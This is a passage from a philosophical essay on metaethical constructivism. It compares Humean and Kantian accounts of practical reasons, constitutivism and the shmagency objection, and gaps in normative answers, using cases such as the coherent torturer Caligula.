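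An agent as strange as Caligula isn't necessarily a counterexample to a Kantian account of agency. In a later paper, *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, Fix (2026) uses his account to explain odd cases that other philosophers treat as counterexamples to claims about the nature of action, such as the claim that people act only for what they see as good. An action can be an unusual use of a capacity without showing that the account of the capacity is false. People are also unreliable judges of which agents are defective. In *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2026) argues that common negative assumptions about disability distort views of what counts as a defect in human agency, and hide the possibility that some disabled ways of acting are compatible with excellence. A Kantian who says that Caligula's agency is defective therefore needs better evidence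 than how unusual he is.

### Mistakes with full attention

The dilemma affects Street too, because nobody can break her means-end rule while paying attention. A person must follow that rule, which the man bound for Rome seemed to break, to judge at all, just as a player must follow the rules of chess to play it.

On the Humean view, then, mistakes come only from ignorance, like Laura's about bluefin tuna, or inattention, like Joe's about the last train. Lavin describes a possible agent whose errors in action all come from defects in theoretical reasoning (reasoning about how things are). Street's deliberators look very much like this, since they misjudge their reasons only when they don't have everything relevant clearly in view.

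That result is surprising because people do seem to make some mistakes while fully aware of what they are doing. Suppose Carol has found a lump. She thinks she has conclusive reason to look after her health, knows that she needs a biopsy, and insists that she has no reason to book one. Most of us would say that fear has made her irrational. Street has to say either that Carol isn't thinking clearly about the biopsy or that she doesn't really judge that she has conclusive reason to protect her health. If Carol is thinking clearly about the biopsy, and thinks about little else, Street has to say the second, which means that Carol isn't making this mistake at all.

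(If Carol admitted that she had a reason to book the biopsy and then failed to book it, Street could easily say that she was failing to do what she had reason to do. The rule is about how judgements fit together, not about whether people act on them.)

Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, notes a similar problem about intentions. Many philosophers think that people are irrational if they intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and don't intend the means. If nobody counts as intending an end unless they also intend the means they believe necessary, nobody can be irrational in this way. On a weaker account, intending an end involves only starting to try to form an intention to take the means. People may fail to form that intention, so they can still be irrational.

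Street could weaken her rule in the same way. She could say that valuing something involves a tendency to see reasons for taking the necessary means, and that fear, exhaustion or habit can block this tendency. Carol's sleepless nights and the relief she would feel at good news would then be good evidence that she values her health, and her denial would be a mistake. Street would give up very little by making this change, and her view would be more believable. But the change would not help her criticise Caligula, who is better than almost anyone at taking the means to his ends.

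### Why be an agent?

If people can break constitutive rules, we can still ask whether they should care about doing so. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being who lacks whatever is constitutive of agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If Korsgaard tells Caligula that he can't count as an agent without valuing humanity, he can reply that he is happy to be a shmagent and ask why he should be an agent instead.

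Enoch compares agency to chess. Suppose you find yourself playing chess, but you don't care who wins and have no reason to. It may be constitutive of chess that players try to checkmate their opponents, but Enoch thinks this gives you no reason to try. Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, makes a related point about knives. The nature of knives determines which ones are good, but not what we should do with them. If someone is using a perfect knife as a murder weapon, there may be conclusive reason to destroy it.

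Ferrero and David Velleman both reply to Enoch that agency is inescapable. People can give up chess and do something else, but whatever they do instead will also be an exercise of agency. Even asking whether to be an agent exercises agency, since it involves looking for and weighing reasons. So anyone who asks Enoch's question is already bound by the rules of agency.

In "Shmagency Revisited", Enoch answers that people can be unable to stop an activity and still have no reason to follow its rules. A prisoner forced to play chess all day for the rest of his life can't leave the game, but he may have no reason to try to win. Constitutivists can reply that the prisoner can think about chess from outside the game, by asking what winning would do for him, whereas nobody can think about agency from outside it. They therefore deny there is a real question about whether to be an agent.

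Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to answer that question, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right, since someone who had no reason to become a father may still have excellent reasons to feed his child. But those reasons plausibly come from the child's needs, not from the definition of a father. A constitutivist still has to explain how the nature of agency can give people reasons without relying on something else that matters.

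Inescapability gives constitutivists a reasonable defence against someone who demands a reason to be an agent, but it doesn't establish that agents have any particular reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ferrero himself concluded in 2019 that it works best as a defence and can't support robust moral norms.

### Leffler's Martians

Even if no agent can stop being an agent, there could be creatures who never were agents in the constitutivist's sense. Leffler imagines Martians whose beliefs and desires explain everything they do, and who have no built-in commitment to Korsgaard's moral law. They are intelligent and knowledgeable, they reflect, they prefer some options to others, and they do what look like actions for what look like reasons. Most Kantians would want the moral law to bind these Martians, but if it binds agents because it is constitutive of their agency, it is unclear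 why it would bind the Martians.

This is a more serious problem for Kantians than Enoch's original question, because Caligula's mind might work as the Martians' minds do. If so, he never had the commitment that was supposed to make torture a mistake for him. A Kantian can insist that anyone who reflects and acts for reasons has that commitment. But then her argument for the value of humanity has to work for every such creature, and appealing to inescapability doesn't make that any easier to show.

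Constitutivists could try to show that being an agent is better than being a shmagent. Leffler replies that whatever makes agency valuable may support some close alternative equally well. Suppose that people who follow the moral law tend to make the world happier, but that the law forbids you to lie to a murderer who comes to your door every Tuesday looking for your friend. Then the value of happiness would favor being a creature committed to the moral law every day except Tuesday over being the kind of agent Korsgaard describes.

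Leffler directs both objections at rules like the means-end rule as well. There could be creatures who usually take the means to their ends because their desires draw their attention to those means, without any commitment to taking them. He thinks taking the means matters for these creatures too, and that it would be awkward to give one explanation of why it matters for them and another for us.

Street can resist this more easily than Korsgaard. She never said that reasons apply to creatures who value nothing, and she already distinguishes valuing from merely wanting. If the Martians only want things, she can say they have no normative reasons, though they may get less of what they want if they ignore the means. If that seems wrong because what they do is so close to valuing, she can widen her account of valuing to include them. The result may be untidy, but she isn't trying to show that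 all these creatures must share some value.

In *Constitutivism's Plight*, another paper from 2024, Leffler asks whether any kind of inescapability could give norms real force. He thinks that a norm with such force must not vary with people's desires, that people must be able both to follow it and to fail to follow it, and that they must be open to criticism when they fail. Of four kinds of inescapability, only the one he calls our plight explains all of this. Our plight is that we constantly face situations in which we have to act, and refusing to act is also a way of acting.

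But this explanation leads to relativism, because what a creature has to live up to depends on how it is constituted, so a Martian's plight differs from ours. Leffler leaves constitutivists to choose between accepting relativism and giving up the explanation. A Humean might happily accept relativism, but a Kantian can't, because she wants a value that holds for every possible deliberator.

### Walking away from a rule

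Hanson thinks Enoch's objection confuses two ways of escaping a rule. If you wear flip-flops to a formal dinner, you break a rule of etiquette, but it may not matter, because the rule may have no authority of its own. If you ought to move your queen in a chess game but leave the game first to take an urgent phone call, you don't break any rule of chess, because the rules apply to you only while you are playing.

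Hanson calls the second kind of escape jurisdictional and thinks it is the mark of constitutive rules. It works only for rules that require people to do something. If a rule forbids moving your knight, you can't break it by leaving the game, since you can move your knight only by playing.

Norms for belief follow the same pattern. In an example Hanson takes from Adam Leite, you are standing by a door at a convention centre, and everyone who has come out has had a dog, so you have strong evidence that the next person will too. If you don't care and never think about it, you do nothing wrong by not forming the belief. If you are wondering about it and still don't form the belief, you have made a mistake. Believing a contradiction is always a mistake. Hanson explains this by saying that norms for belief are constitutive of considering a particular question, so people can avoid some of them by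 not considering it.

Morality doesn't seem to work like this. A driver who passes an injured cyclist can't escape the duty to help by losing interest in whether to help. Hanson therefore thinks constitutivism suits belief better than morality, although she doesn't consider this a decisive objection to moral constitutivism. If moral constitutivists can show that moral rules govern an activity nobody can stop, they can explain why nobody can escape those rules. She thinks Ferrero's appeal to inescapability is the right kind of reply.

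Leffler is less confident about belief. He imagines arguing about politics with someone who says he only entertains his claims and doesn't believe them, so he needn't respond to evidence against them. We would think the evidence mattered anyway. Hanson could reply that this man is plainly considering the question, whatever he calls his state of mind. That reply is plausible, but it implies that norms for belief are harder to escape than norms for chess.

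The distinction creates a difficulty for Korsgaard's treatment of the Mafioso. She says that he should have gone on reflecting until there was nothing left to ask. This rule tells people to do something, and if it applies only to people who are reflecting, the Mafioso can avoid it by stopping. A Caligula who never wonders whether his prisoners' pain counts against torturing them may also do nothing wrong as a deliberator. To hold either man responsible for the questions he didn't ask, Korsgaard needs reflection to be as inescapable as action, but people stop reflecting all the time.

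Hanson thinks Enoch's argument fails if his worry is instead that constitutive rules don't matter. The example of chess shows only that some constitutive rules have no authority of their own. Others might have it, and this might be a basic fact with no further explanation. She concludes that a constitutivist can also be a realist. I think she is right, but this does little to help Korsgaard. Constructivists turned to constitutive rules to explain why some norms have authority, and her proposal would leave that authority unexplained.

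### Calling someone's final values wrong

Suppose Caligula has reflected for decades, knows every relevant fact, and still values torture above everything else. If valuing humanity is a rule for valuing anything, and he breaks it, a critic can say that he has no values but not that his values are wrong. Deliberation would then never end in a torturer's values, but only because a process that ended in them wouldn't count as deliberation, and his prisoners would be in as much danger as before.

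If he is using a capacity imperfectly, as in Fix's account, his values can be wrong even after very long deliberation. The critic should be able to say what the imperfection is without simply pointing to the torture. Otherwise she is inferring that he deliberated badly because she dislikes his conclusion, which a realist could do just as well.

She also needs the rule to have authority over Caligula. If Enoch is right, Caligula may be a bad agent the way some people are bad chess players, which leaves open whether he has any reason to change. If the rule's authority depends on how a creature is constituted, she has to find out whether his mind is enough like hers. If its authority is a basic fact, he may be wrong whatever he values, but for the kind of reason realists give.

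Street's rules raise fewer doubts about their authority. If Ann asks why she should buy a calculator, Street can answer that she needs one to count her blades of grass, which Ann already cares about. Street could give Caligula the same sort of answer if he asked why he should sharpen his knives. Her rules are easy to justify to him because they don't require him to care about anything new.

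## When does each view leave no right answer at all?

A deliberator can reach a wrong answer only if there is a right one. Ann's love of counting and the facts about arithmetic settle that she has reason to buy a calculator, so she is mistaken if she denies it. But suppose someone's values conflict and nothing settles which should take priority. She may deliberate carelessly, but neither decision can be wrong.

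A gap in someone's standards is different from a tie. If two loaves of bread are equally good, the right answer is that either will do, and a penny off the price of one makes it the better buy. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician rarely faces a tie. If the law firm offered her another ten pounds a year, she would probably be just as torn. Her standards leave open how the two careers compare, rather than ranking them as equally good.

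### Which value comes first?

Alex, the smoker, enjoys cigarettes and also wants to be healthy in his seventies. Starting from his enjoyment, he can conclude that he should keep smoking and accept the damage to his health, but starting from his wish to be healthy, he can conclude that he should stop. Street accepts that if the result really depended on an arbitrary choice of starting point, there would be no fact about what Alex has reason to do.

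Philosophical Disquisitions sets out several ways Street can avoid this. Alex may already have a view, perhaps one he has never put into words, about how much future health he should give up for present pleasure. If that view survives scrutiny, it settles the matter. If he has no such view, the value that is more fundamental to him takes priority, usually because it bears on more of his life. If neither value is more fundamental, he has a real dilemma and may have to make a radical choice, meaning one he makes for no reason. Street is reluctant to conclude that anyone has reached this point, because she thinks many apparent dilemmas come from ignorance.

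*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* (Levy 2019) retells an example of Street's that shows how the more fundamental value is supposed to take priority. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to lead a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, and she is allergic to them. She ought not to eat it, because her judgement about a long life and a great many of her other judgements support each other, whereas hardly anything else in her life depends on the chili.

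That case is easy because one isolated whim conflicts with nearly everything else the woman cares about. Greif asks what happens when one strong value conflicts with several weaker ones. His example is a closeted lesbian whose sexuality conflicts with her religion and her fear of rejection. We can call her Ruth and assume, for simplicity, that we can measure how strong her values are. She values living openly with the woman she loves at 5, and her parents' approval and her place in her church at 3 each. She would lose both her parents' approval and her place in her church by living openly.

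If Ruth takes her strongest value first, she begins with living openly. The other two values are each weaker and conflict with it, so they give way, and she has conclusive reason to come out. If she uses the same values and facts but adds up the strengths on each side, her parents and her church come to 6, which is more than the 5 for living openly, so she has conclusive reason to keep her relationship secret.

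Each result also depends on how Ruth counts her values. What she values at 5 might really be two things, her love for her partner and her honesty, at 2.5 each. Taking the strongest value first would then mean starting with her parents' approval, and she would have reason to keep quiet. Splitting a value this way doesn't change the result of adding, but adding can count the same thing twice. If her parents would disapprove largely because their church does, perhaps 2 of the 3 points for their approval are already included in the points for the church. The total against coming out is then 4, and she should come out after all.

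The concept of valuing doesn't seem to favour any of these methods. Greif argues that it doesn't even require people to put a stronger value before a single weaker one. He imagines a smoker who values his health more than cigarettes but reasons from his love of cigarettes anyway. We may think he is reasoning badly, but he still values things, since he bases his decisions on what he enjoys. If valuing did require putting stronger values first, nobody could give too little weight to something they value, because anyone who seemed to do so would have stopped valuing. Street wants to allow for that mistake in Alex's case.

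If the rule isn't constitutive, Street seems to need an independent truth about how to rank values, but she doesn't believe in such truths. Greif considers whether the ranking could come from a further judgement the agent makes about the order in which to consider her values. Few people have ever thought about that order, and he concludes that those who haven't would have no reasons at all.

This last step goes too far, because the order matters only where values conflict. Ann has a reason to buy a calculator without ranking her values, and Nora has reason to stop giving her grandson honey whichever of her values she considers first. Conflicts between values are common, and Greif's argument threatens Street's answers to them, but it leaves many of her other answers unaffected.

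A Humean also has a good reply about the simple conflict between two values. To value health more than cigarettes is, at least in part, to tend to choose health when one has both clearly in view. On this account, "put the stronger value first" describes what it is for a value to be stronger, and is not an extra rule that people could adopt or reject. A smoker can occasionally put the weaker value first, just as a generous person can occasionally be mean. But if he did so every time, calmly and with everything in view, we would have no basis for saying that he valued his health more.

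Ruth's case may then have an answer too. The concept of valuing doesn't determine whether two 3s outweigh a 5, but Ruth may have a settled tendency to choose one way when she thinks carefully about all three things together. If so, her own psychology determines the answer, even though no general rule could. But she may incline towards her parents after a Sunday service and towards her partner after a weekend away, however long she thinks about it. Then she has no settled tendency, and a Humean should say that there is no right answer.

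Even the means-end rule leaves something open in Ruth's case. Greif reports Michael Bratman's observation that philosophers defend several versions of this rule and that Street's statements of it vary, some referring to conclusive reasons for an end and others to any reason for it. Ruth has some reason to keep her parents' approval, but it may not be conclusive. If it isn't, and keeping their approval would require renting a second flat, the broader version of the rule gives her some reason to rent one and the narrower version doesn't. This gap is smaller than the one about strengths, because a weak reason to rent a flat wouldn't usually change what she ought to do.

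### Soup or salad

Levy describes a stranger kind of gap. You judge that you ought to have something for lunch, and the café has soup and salad. You judge that you ought to order the soup and not the salad, but you also judge the reverse, though you know you can't have both dishes. You hold these two judgements at the same time, rather than wavering between them.

On Street's view, nobody can knowingly make such contradictory judgements, so you haven't really made either one, and neither gives you a reason. The more fundamental value can't settle the matter either, since both preferences are weak and nothing important in your life depends on them. You know that the soup and the salad are both filling and cheap, but you don't take this to be a reason to order either. So her view seems to imply that you have no reason to order either. Most of us would say that you have some reason to order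 each and are confused about how strong those reasons are.

Street could try to derive these reasons from your judgement that you ought to have lunch. The means-end rule gives you a reason to take any necessary means, and having the soup or the salad is necessary, but neither dish is necessary by itself. Suppose people also have a reason to take any sufficient means to what they ought to do. You would then have a reason to order each dish, because either would be sufficient for having lunch.

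But eating isn't the only way to end your hunger. In an example Levy takes from John Broome, killing yourself would end it too, and it seems you have no reason to do that. Defenders of the principle reply that you do have a reason, but one so weak that it sounds absurd to mention it. Levy objects that Street can't give this reply, because it would override most people's judgement that they have no reason at all to kill themselves to relieve their hunger. That judgement may be as deeply held as any they have.

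Street could exclude any means that you judge you have no reason to take. But Levy thinks Street would then have to make the same exception for necessary means, which would undermine her treatment of the traveller who must get to Rome. The traveller doesn't realise that she has to fly, so she reasonably judges that she has no reason to board a plane. Given the exception, the traveller's ignorance would leave her with no reason to go to Rome.

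I think Street should accept the principle about sufficient means without the exception. The trivial reason doesn't override anything important. Someone who values her life has overwhelming reason to stay alive, and she is wrong only in believing that there is no reason at all for the alternative. Street already lets facts about means refute beliefs of this kind, since the ignorant traveller is wrong to think that she has no reason to board a plane. Schwartz and Velasco's proposal, that people have a reason to do whatever makes something they value more likely, gives the same result for lunch.

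You would then have some reason to choose the soup and some reason to choose the salad, but no right answer about which to choose. Many choices about lunch seem to be like this, though going hungry would still be a mistake.

### Changing one's mind and changing one's values

A person's tendencies take time to change, and this produces another kind of gap. To answer Greif's doubt about whether Alex is misjudging his values or changing them, Street needs something other than Alex's latest decision to settle how much he values his health. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, makes a parallel point about which of a person's judgements conflict. If the person's own opinion settled that, she would answer to no standard beyond her own attitudes. Sankaran proposes that the deliberations of the person's community determine what her judgements commit her to. This might settle what follows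 from valuing one's health, but not whether Alex still values his.

The smoker's savings and his fear of every cough are evidence that he values his health enough to make smoking a mistake. But suppose he stops saving at fifty, stops worrying about his cough at fifty-five and has forgotten his plans by sixty. Smoking is probably still a mistake for him at fifty and probably no longer one by sixty. In between, there may be several years in which it is neither true nor false that he values his health enough to make it a mistake, just as there is no exact day on which a child becomes an adult.

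Someone can also change their values deliberately. The comments on Philosophical Disquisitions' account of Street discuss a surgeon, Mark, who has devoted his life to helping the sick. A stranger offers him a fortune to botch an operation, and he would almost certainly escape prosecution. Mark's whole life counts against accepting, but perhaps he could treat the offer as a chance to abandon everything he has believed in and become someone else. The blog's author isn't sure what a constructivist can say about this, except that it would require a much larger upheaval.

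A Humean can also say that while Mark is deciding, he has conclusive reason to refuse because he is still devoted to his patients, so accepting would be a mistake. He might later be glad he accepted, but that doesn't give him a reason to accept now unless he already cares about being glad or his future reasons have some authority over him. But if he does accept and his old values disappear, he may never have a reason to regret it.

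### Judging an earlier self

Mark, Greif's former Klansman, condemns what he did when he was thoroughly racist, although on Street's view he then had no conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan. Can his later self be right about his earlier one, or the reverse? Jaeger's earlier argument in "The Wisdom of Hindsight and the Limits of Humean Constructivism" (2015) inspired Greif's objection.

Jaeger is interested in reasons that people discover only in hindsight, and only because their values have changed. For example, a man who cared only about promotion in his thirties might come to love his family in his fifties and say that he had good reason to spend more time with his children when they were small. He hasn't learned anything new about their childhood. His values in his thirties can't have produced this reason, and if the reason didn't exist then, it is hard to see how his claim can be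 true now.

Jaeger thinks Blackburn and Gibbard can do somewhat better. On their quasi-realist views, calling the man's claim true is little more than agreeing with it, so they can agree with him and leave open whether the reason really existed. Street objects that, given their naturalistic view of the world, they ought to deny that it did. Jaeger answers that if Street herself tried to allow for such reasons, she would face an even worse version of the same inconsistency, and that if she doesn't, she has to discount reasons that are central to how people develop morally.

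One Humean response is that the man's remorse implies nothing about the reasons he had. Salow defends a similar separation in the opposite direction. Sometimes a change in what a person is partial to casts a good light on something she did that was wrong at the time. Salow argues that she then shouldn't feel remorse and others can't legitimately blame her, although the act was still wrong. For example, a mother might have had excellent reasons not to have a child when she did, and yet be right not to wish now that she had waited. A Humean might hope that remorse can also be appropriate when the agent had no reason to act differently, but Salow's argument doesn't establish this.

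Greif considers another response, that the former Klansman's regret expresses his present opposition to racism and isn't really about the past. He points out that anyone who says this must explain why regret seems to be about the past. But we don't need to deny that regret is about the past. The father of grown-up children can regret missing their childhood, because he now cares about it and it is gone.

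He can't always pass on what he has learned. Suppose he tells a younger colleague, "You have every reason to go home to your children." On Street's view, this is true for most ambitious people, because they care about their children more than they show. But if the colleague is just as he used to be and cares only about promotion, the advice is false. Jaeger is right that this is a real problem for her view, because people often value the advice of those who have changed for what the change taught them.

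Greif extends his objection to the future, arguing that if my values are going to change radically, I can't now correctly judge the person I will become, so I can't set long-term goals about who to be. This seems wrong, because people have values about their own futures, and these give them reasons now. In Parfit's example from *Reasons and Persons*, a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to have become more conservative by the time he inherits. So he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks.

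On the Humean view, the young man has excellent reasons to do this. If he has changed by middle age as much as he fears, the older man may have excellent reasons to ask his wife to revoke the document. Each can be entirely right about his own reasons. But there is no answer to which of them is right about the land, except from the standpoint of someone else, such as the wife or the peasants.

Shemmer thinks future reasons should sometimes count in the present, which might make the two men's reasons less different. If the older man's reasons count for the younger man, the younger man already has some reason to keep the land. But he must then also resolve the conflict between the socialist's reasons and the landowner's, and there may be nothing in either standpoint that determines how much the other should count.

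### Mistakes that change the right answer

Values can also change by accident. Nora could lose her love of songbirds through a bad argument and have no remaining value by which to recognize the mistake. In Greif's abstract version of this problem, someone starts with five judgements, of which the first three are correct by the standards of the rest. Two other judgements, which she hasn't thought of, are also correct. She wrongly gives up the first judgement, then wrongly gives up the second and adopts a new one. The judgements that are now correct for her are the fourth, the fifth, the new one and another she hasn't thought of, none of which was correct for her at the start.

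Ruth's case shows how this could happen. Suppose she really weighs things by adding them, so that her parents' approval and her church together, at 6, outweigh living openly, at 5. One day she misreads a letter and thinks her church is about to expel her. She stays away, makes other friends, and after some years no longer cares about the church. Only her parents' approval, at 3, now counts against living openly, so she has conclusive reason to come out. If she had read the letter more carefully, she would have had conclusive reason to stay silent.

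A Humean can't say that she was wrong before and is right now, though many readers will think that her mistake did her good. She was right in each period by the standards she had then. She did misread the letter and act on a false belief, but it doesn't follow that her present values are mistaken.

Greif thinks this makes it hard to take one's reasons seriously, since they may rest entirely on past errors. I don't find this convincing, because people often acquire real reasons through mistakes. A man who marries because of a lie may still have children whom he loves and has every reason to look after. It would be absurd for him to take their needs less seriously just because he would never have met their mother if he had known the truth.

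There is also a partial remedy, because many people care about how their values change and would be unhappy to learn that they had lost one through a misunderstanding. If Ruth is like this and finds the letter again, she has a reason to consider whether to return to the value she lost. Returning to it may not restore what she felt, though, and if she doesn't care how she came to her values, she has no reason even to consider it. A Humean therefore has to accept that some early errors permanently affect what is correct for a person.

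Accepting some gaps is less damaging. A realist can also think that there is no right answer about whether to be a lawyer or a musician, so gaps as such are no reason to prefer realism. But a realist can avoid making them depend so heavily on one person's state of mind. On the Humean view, if Ruth wavers forever, there is no right answer for her, while a friend in the same position with firmer preferences has one. That is quite plausible for choices about careers and love affairs, but much less so if someone wavers forever about whether to betray a friend.

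### Is the categorical imperative too thin?

Kantians offer a standard that doesn't depend on how firmly anyone holds their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the categorical imperative requires people to test their motives by asking whether the principle behind them could be a universal law, binding everyone with rational capacities. In Kant's best-known example, a man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man couldn't get his loan that way. So he may not act on this principle.

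Cohen, Gibbard and Scanlon have all doubted that such a formal requirement can settle people's particular duties. Cohen's Mafioso already lives by a law, and the idea of a law alone doesn't determine the law's content. Gibbard's Caligula is consistent, but consistency doesn't determine what he should pursue. Scanlon's own test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and applying it requires judgements about reasons that the test doesn't supply.

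The requirement also gives different results for the same act under different descriptions. "Kill people who are inconvenient to you" could hardly be a law for everyone. But when the Mafioso shoots an informer, he might say that his principle is to punish people who betray an oath they freely took, which much less obviously fails the test. A Kantian can answer that the test applies to the principle the Mafioso really acts on, whatever he says it is. That rules out dishonest descriptions, but the Mafioso may honestly believe this one.

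Sometimes two incompatible options both seem to pass Kant's test, or both seem to fail it. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), Sartre describes a student in occupied France who could either escape to join the Free French in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him after losing her other son. Kant says never to treat people merely as means. If the student stays, he treats his mother as an end but risks treating those who are fighting for him as means. If he goes, the reverse is true. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

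Kantians reply that the categorical imperative was never meant to settle such questions alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is the basic standard of rationality in thinking and acting, as well as a decision procedure. Andrews Reath reads Kant as a constructivist about only a limited set of general moral principles. Engstrom and Oliver Sensen think that Kant constructs the authority that moral laws have over human beings, but not their content. Korsgaard gets particular obligations from practical identities, which people must test against the requirement of universality. On her view, the student has obligations as a son and as a Frenchman, and he must use the categorical imperative to test whether he may have those loyalties at all.

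This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a complete moral code. Grammar rules out many sentences without determining what anyone should write, and that isn't a flaw. But this answer also means that most of a person's particular obligations come from roles that vary from person to person. The student may have two acceptable identities that require different things, and Korsgaard has no general way to rank them.

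### What each view leaves open

Neither view leaves a gap about Caligula. The gaps concern more ordinary people.

A strict Kantian may say that Ruth must not lie to her parents about her relationship, however much she values their approval. This settles part of her question, whereas a Humean would first need to know how much she values honesty. But silence isn't always lying, so she may still have to choose between saying nothing and coming out. If both are permissible, a Kantian will probably tell her to consider what it means to her to be a daughter, a churchgoer and a partner. She then has to weigh these against each other, and whether two 3s outweigh a 5 is as hard a question for the Kantian as for the Humean. Levy thinks his lunch problem also affects Korsgaard, since she too holds that people must meet standards of consistency to will anything.

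A Humean can even answer some questions that a Kantian can't. Suppose someone has to decide how much of her income to give to strangers and how much to spend on her children. On Street's account, her own views settle the matter if they are firm and stable and survive scrutiny. Kant thought the duty to help others leaves people some latitude about how much to do, and Korsgaard admits she hasn't shown that the moral law always overrides more particular obligations. So a Kantian can say that the woman would be wrong to give strangers no weight, but may not be able to say exactly how much they should get.

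The Kantian has the advantage when values change. If valuing anything commits people to valuing humanity, the former Klansman had a reason to respect his victims even when he hated them, and he is right to say so now. No bad argument could rid him of that commitment, because he would take it on again as soon as he valued anything else. But humanity is the only value that Korsgaard's argument secures in this way. Ruth can still stop caring about her church because she misread a letter, and once she has, a Kantian has no more to say than a Humean about whether she ought to have kept caring about it.

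## Can human nature or social life rule out a coherent torturer's values?

On Street's early view, a coherent torturer such as Caligula overlooks no reason. Kantians can say that he overlooks one, but only if acting for reasons commits everyone to valuing humanity. Several philosophers have looked for a standard between these views. They base it on something contingent, such as human nature or a shared way of life, that no single person can change just by wanting different things. If that standard rules out torture, Caligula could be wrong without contradicting himself.

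### Taste as a model for reasons

Dorsey (2018), in *A Perfectionist Humean Constructivism*, takes inspiration from Hume's writing on art. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume treats beauty as a feeling in people rather than a quality in things, but he still thinks it absurd to rank a minor poet with Milton. He explains that human beings are built alike, so certain things are fitted to please them, although many people are in no condition to notice, just as a man with a fever is a bad judge of flavours. He also retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One detects leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found at the bottom.

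Dorsey applies this idea to reasons. He holds that humanity's shared evaluative nature at least partly determines what a person has reason to do, and denies that the person's own values determine it. As in Hume's essay, a person's judgements count only if the person is in a "sound state". Dorsey insists on just one condition for this, "an acquaintance requirement", in a passage quoted by Bagnoli. A man who has never had a friend, for example, is in no position to say that friendship is worthless.

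On this view, people can be wrong about what is worth wanting for its own sake, which Street rules out. If the friendless man is coherent and nothing else he values favours friendship, Street has to let his judgement stand. Dorsey can compare him to the man with the fever. Dorsey could make the same comparison for Caligula if a taste for other people's agony is a defect in a human being.

Acquaintance with torture will not show that cruelty distorts human nature, since Caligula knows torture better than almost anyone. For centuries, crowds in Roman arenas enjoyed watching people die, so Dorsey needs some other way to show that cruelty isn't simply part of human nature. Hume allowed for differences in taste that are nobody's fault. He thought a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken.

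Even if torture goes against human nature, Caligula can ask why that should matter to him. Much of the appeal of Street's view is that people's reasons come from what they themselves care about. If Caligula has never felt pity, telling him that human beings are built to feel it is rather like telling someone who hates coriander that most people enjoy it. And if he is mistaken because his values are so far from other people's, then a harmless eccentric like Ann, who devotes her life to counting blades of grass, may be mistaken too. Some readers will welcome that result, but accepting it means giving up the tolerance that draws many people to Humean views.

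### Social creatures and shared words

Julia Driver's 2017 version depends on the standpoint of social beings who evaluate things. She thinks that certain reasons apply to all such beings, whatever else they care about. In passages Bagnoli quotes, Driver suggests that social beings treat another's well-being as "at least some reason to act", and that doing so may be psychologically necessary for them.

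Driver draws on Hume's account of how people are able to discuss character. Hume observed that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, but when he calls that person vicious, he expects his hearers to agree, so he has to judge from a point of view they could share. In another of Hume's examples, someone may be fonder of a loyal servant than of Marcus Brutus, who lived long ago, without claiming that the servant's character is more admirable. Driver argues that social beings have a strong interest in understanding one another, and that this corrected perspective allows them to communicate and criticise one another.

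Bias is the clearest mistake this explains. Suppose a man calls a colleague wicked because she got the job he wanted. He has used a shared word to express a private grudge, and he is wrong even if the grudge fits with everything else he values. Anyone who uses such words can make this mistake, human or not.

Caligula can use the word "cruel" as his victims do, agree that it describes him, and carry on torturing people. Hume conceded that people's hearts do not always follow their general judgements. For her argument to apply to Caligula, Driver needs her stronger claim that social beings necessarily give some weight to others' well-being. If every social being does so, then Caligula, who gives it none, is not a social being, and her argument does not apply to him. If giving such weight is only part of what we recognise as moral behaviour, he can agree that he does not behave morally.

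Bagnoli also thinks that Driver's account risks being circular, and that its appeal to naturalism makes this worse. The worry is understandable, since Driver chooses the perspective that supports people's practices of criticism, and whether those practices deserve support is itself a question about value.

### Norms that a community can own

James Lenman would change Street's account of what people do when they judge that something is a reason. In *Expressivism and Constructivism* (2012), he calls her view "attractive but unstable". Street says that such a judgement is neither an ordinary belief nor a desire. Lenman argues that if it is a belief, Street has to tell us what the person believes. It can't be that the judgement withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other judgements, because we would then need to know the content of those judgements, and so on. If it is closer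 to a desire, Street may as well join expressivists such as Gibbard, who think that calling something a reason expresses an attitude.

Lenman recommends joining them. On his version, someone who calls a consideration a reason favours letting it guide deliberation and action, provided that it and the concerns it serves can survive scrutiny.

This also helps with an objection from Scanlon that Lenman finds powerful. Scanlon argues that testing my judgements about reasons against one another until they fit will lead me to the right answer only if the judgements I made along the way were sound, so the testing can't be what makes a judgement sound. But if the process starts from desires, it doesn't need true judgements to work on. Lenman compares it to checking whether something is red, where people look again, change the lighting and ask others what they see. Desires can likewise become more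 like judgements when people check whether the desires are stable, coherent and shared.

Shared standards matter most in Lenman's later work. In *The Possibility of Moral Community*, Lenman (2024) describes creatures like us who aim to live by common standards, expect each other to do so, and hold people responsible when they don't. These standards depend on the community's history and passions. Lenman thinks it is "idle to be troubled by that" if people can take ownership of the standards and live by them together.

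In *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, Maclure (2020) makes a similar point by comparing values to money, law and football tournaments. All of these exist only because of what people do and believe, but no individual can abolish them. A man who abuses his children can't escape blame by rejecting the norm against it. Maclure adds that whole societies can discover mistakes by testing their moral judgements for coherence. For example, a society that forbids doctors to help patients die may have to admit that the ban doesn't fit its other convictions if it already lets patients refuse life-saving treatment and lets doctors keep dying patients unconscious until the end.

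So both Lenman and Maclure can say that Caligula acts wrongly and that we may hold him responsible, without finding a contradiction in his values. But this condemnation comes from the community, and it doesn't show that he misjudged anything by his own standards.

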